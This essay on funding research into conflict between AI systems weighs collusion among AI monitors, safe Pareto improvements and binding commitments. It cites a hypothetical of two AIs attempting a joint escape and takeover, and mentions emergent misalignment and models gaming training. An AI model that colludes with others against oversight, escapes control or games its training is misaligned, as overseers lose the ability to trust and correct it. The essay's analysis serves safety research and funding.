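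Any donor who wants aligned AI can support the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on malicious "personas" without accepting the motive behind it. The Center studies these patterns of character, which a language model can pick up in training, because it considers them especially worrying for s-risks. It contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more broadly. It also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple way to steer what a model generalises from its training. Anthropic found that the technique helps prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to game its training. OpenAI and Anthropic are already doing follow-up work, which lowers the value of the next grant.

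### The work that gains

Money and effort would shift most toward experiments on whether AI systems that check each other will collude against people. One worry about this work is that breaking up an alliance of misaligned AIs could start a war between them, but that counts for much less once suffering no longer takes priority.

Practical work on commitments between states, such as faster verification, would also gain money and effort relative to theories about distant rivals. This work helps while humans are still in charge, which is when people focused on near-term harm or survival have the most to protect. Chi similarly thinks that making AIs wiser matters most if humans keep control, and that it might do harm if they don't.

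Helping human negotiators also becomes more attractive. Finnveden suggests that AI mediators could search through deals with more parties and more options than people can handle. They might also let a government explore an awkward proposal without seeming weak, because it could dismiss anything its AI suggested as a mistake. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, has given a Harvard team $213,707 for AI that helps negotiators in humanitarian crises. The team plans to test it with frontline negotiators. If it works, it will benefit people long before anyone needs to know how a superintelligent AI would use resources in space. But companies will probably pay for commercial negotiation tools anyway, so charitable funding should go to the cases they neglect.

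### Cooperation that turns into collusion

A tool that helps AIs make peace can also help them act together against someone else. In the earlier example, where two AIs could attempt a joint escape, a reward of 60 was enough to get a report because each expected its partner to inform. If both can bind themselves to stay silent, taking part is worth 500 to each, so the reward has to exceed 500, more than eight times as much.

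Whether to build such a tool can depend on the weight given to suffering. Suppose it lowers the chance of a war between AIs by 4 in a million but raises the chance of a joint takeover by 3 in a million. A quarter of those wars would have wiped out humanity, and another eighth would have caused suffering on an astronomical scale. The takeover would not cause such suffering, but it would end human control, which counts here as a loss on the level of extinction. Per million cases, the tool then prevents 1 extinction-level loss and causes 3, for a net score of −2 if only those losses count. It also prevents 0.5 cases of astronomical suffering. If each of these counts ten times as much as an extinction, the total becomes +3, but at equal weight it is −1.5.

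The conflict is less severe if developers can control where agents use the tool. AIs that guard one another inside a company have no obvious need for private channels or binding promises of silence, whereas the AIs of rival states may need both to agree on a truce. A developer could also require that the human principals approve every binding agreement and can read it. But software spreads, and an agent that learns to make such promises in one setting may find a way to make them in another.

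The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to deal with this through "differential progress", which means advancing skills that make people better off in many settings faster than skills that also help with deception and coercion. The two kinds of skill are hard to tell apart when the ability to keep a promise also makes a threat believable. One of the foundation's grants supports work at Uppsala University on measuring coercive abilities in AI systems. Without such measurements, researchers could describe almost any project on cooperation as differential progress.

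### Commitments that enable both SPIs and races

AIs can't use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) unless they can make binding commitments, but the same ability lets them lock in incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to advance cooperative commitments ahead of other kinds. Enabling SPIs can still conflict with preventing a race to commit first. The simplest way to prevent the race is to wait before committing, but a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment.

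An AI could reduce this conflict by committing early to a milder way of settling clashes with any AI that does the same, and deciding later how much to demand. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a funding call for several of the necessary tools, including commitments that depend on each other, limits on what an AI can delegate, and ways to prove that a commitment is no longer in force.

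But if the AIs expect milder clashes, they may demand more. In the earlier race over 100 units, milder penalties raised the chance of a clash from 4 per cent to about 11 per cent. Such a fallback is worth having only if a milder clash does less than about 36 per cent as much harm as the original. A suffering-focused person will often accept it, since a contest that spares everyone from torture removes most of what they fear. Someone who wants humanity to stay in control should refuse if people would still lose everything in half of the milder contests. The problem goes away if the AIs make the same demands as they would have without the SPI. Extinction-focused donors therefore have particular reason to fund ways of verifying that demands stay the same before they pay to spread SPIs.

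### Who is paying, and for what reasons

Most of the large sums announced for this field in 2025 and 2026 come from funders who cite general safety or economic benefits. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put nearly £50 million into *Scaling Trust*, a programme to help AI agents coordinate securely. It includes a prize pool of several million pounds and a physical arena where agents will run autonomous organisations in a small economy. ARIA says secure agents could save people time and allow valuable new kinds of exchange. The work is closest to verification and commitments, and its rationale doesn't depend on s-risks or even on catastrophe.

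ARIA is also a partner in the Schmidt Sciences call, which offers up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced it in June with the Cooperative AI Foundation and support from Google.org. The stated reason is that most safety tests examine one model at a time, while millions of agents built by different organisations may soon interact. The call explicitly covers detecting and preventing collusion, and also includes commitments and defences against threats. It doesn't mention SPIs, but its coverage of conditional commitments would leave room for some work on them.

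The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lets applicants request up to $300,000 for a smaller project or up to $1 million for a larger one. One of its selection criteria is whether a market failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This criterion is useful to donors on any of the four grounds, because it steers money away from protections that customers would demand anyway.

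Government interest also extends to standards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists multi-agent stability among its principles for managing risks from AI agents, along with more familiar ones such as human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent.

Individual projects on threats and escalation receive much smaller sums. The first three grants below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the last two are October 2026 grants from Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

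| Direction | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Threat resistance | Center on Long-Term Risk: how training gives AIs goals such as spite | £74,344 |
| Threat resistance | Uppsala University: measuring coercive abilities | 639,830 Swedish kronor |
| Escalation | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute: how interactions between AI agents could endanger peace | 373,000 Swedish kronor |
| Escalation | Dialogues on AI and nuclear risks, with exercises that inform UN discussions | $100,000 |
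| Escalation | How conflict in space could lead to nuclear use | $80,000 |

Founders Pledge justifies its fund as a way to protect everyone alive today, especially from threats that could cut short humanity's future. Longview Philanthropy, another large adviser to donors, supports work on AI and nuclear weapons to prevent catastrophes. Neither rationale needs a suffering-focused premise.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the clear exception, because its stated purpose is to reduce s-risks. It sought $400,000 for its 2026 plans, which is 4% of the maximum for the joint call. The money was for up to three more researchers on personas, one researcher on when it is safe to intervene against s-risks, a community coordinator, and computing. None of these posts is specifically for SPI research, though the Center also planned to turn its SPI proposals into concrete requests to AI companies.

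Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is an important funder on both sides of this divide. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, it gave away about $30 million in 2025, and its aims include reducing existential risks from conflict. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile lists up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments. Macroscopic, then under an earlier name, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page also lists it as a donor, along with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

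### A convenient coincidence?

Readers may be suspicious when an organisation picks a project to prevent extreme suffering and then reports that it is also the best way to achieve everyone else's aims. An essay that effective altruists often cite on this problem gives the fictional example of Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he learns that his friend cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too.

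Oliver could be right, but it would be surprising. The best option for one aim is rarely the best for another, even when the two aims usually go together. Fast runners also tend to throw far, but the world's best sprinter is very unlikely to be its best discus thrower. Reaching the top in one event means giving up some training in the other, and with many good athletes competing, someone else will probably have a small advantage. If the four rankings of conflict research were unrelated, the same one of the five directions would have a 1 in 125 chance of coming first in all of them. They are related, so the true chance is higher, but agreement at the top would still need explaining.

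People with different values should welcome much of the same work on preventing war between AIs, because such a war can kill people now, end humanity, waste resources and cause extreme suffering. They could still disagree about what to fund first. It also matters who is at peace, since a truce between two misaligned AIs that have taken over doesn't help someone who wanted humanity to stay in charge.

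The essay on the opera recommends checking whether a change of aim has led to a change of plan. Someone who gives up the suffering-focused premise but keeps the same list of projects has probably found new reasons for an old decision. The Cooperative AI Foundation passes this check fairly well. Its earlier grants include a contest for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners and a Harvard project on combining many people's preferences, and neither is an obvious choice for someone focused on s-risks. The same check applies within a research direction. A donor concerned with current harm should test whether today's assistants threaten their users, while a suffering-focused donor should want to know whether an AI that lacks spite would still lack it once people no longer control it.

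Agreement between organisations is also weaker evidence if they share people and money. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025. He is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. This isn't improper, and he may well be right about what deserves funding, but the three organisations' support for similar work shouldn't count as three independent judgements. Interest from ARIA and funders of nuclear diplomacy is better evidence that parts of the field appeal to people who don't share its original values.

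### Choosing while unsure about values

Many donors don't know how much extra weight suffering deserves. They could average the possible weights in proportion to their confidence in each. In the original scoring example, direction A lowers both extinction risk and s-risk, while direction C lowers extinction risk by more. A beats C only if an s-risk weighs more than four times as much as extinction. A donor undecided between weights of 1 and 10 who uses this average would choose A if they think the higher weight is more than one-third likely to be right.

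Averaging can let an extreme view decide the matter even when the donor thinks that view is almost certainly wrong. If the donor is 99 per cent sure that the weight is 1 but gives a 1 per cent chance to a weight of 1,000, the average is about 11, and A beats C by 12 to 5. Averaging also assumes that the views share a common scale of value, but there may be no fact about how a unit of harm on one view compares with a unit on another.

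Donors who dislike this result can divide their budget according to their confidence in each view. Someone who is 20 per cent confident in a suffering-focused view might spend a fifth of the money on that view's priorities, probably SPIs, and the rest on AI checkers and commitments between states. This prevents any one view from determining the whole budget, however high the stakes are on that view. The drawback is that the donor may fund projects that work against each other, such as a tool for binding agreements between AIs and a project to stop them from colluding. It makes sense to drop such pairs first and look for work that is useful on every view with serious support. Reducing spite in early AIs is a good candidate, and so are precautions against locking in a successor's demands.

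Two donors with firm but different values can do something similar by trading. Suppose each has $1 million. The suffering-focused donor's favourite project is worth 10 to her and 1 to the other donor, who wants to prevent extinction. His favourite is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. If each funds their own favourite, she gets 10 and he gets 11. But if each million spent on precautions against early lock-in is worth 7 to both of them, they can both fund those precautions and get 14 each. The trade fails if a second million spent on precautions would achieve little, or if either donor secretly planned to fund them anyway.
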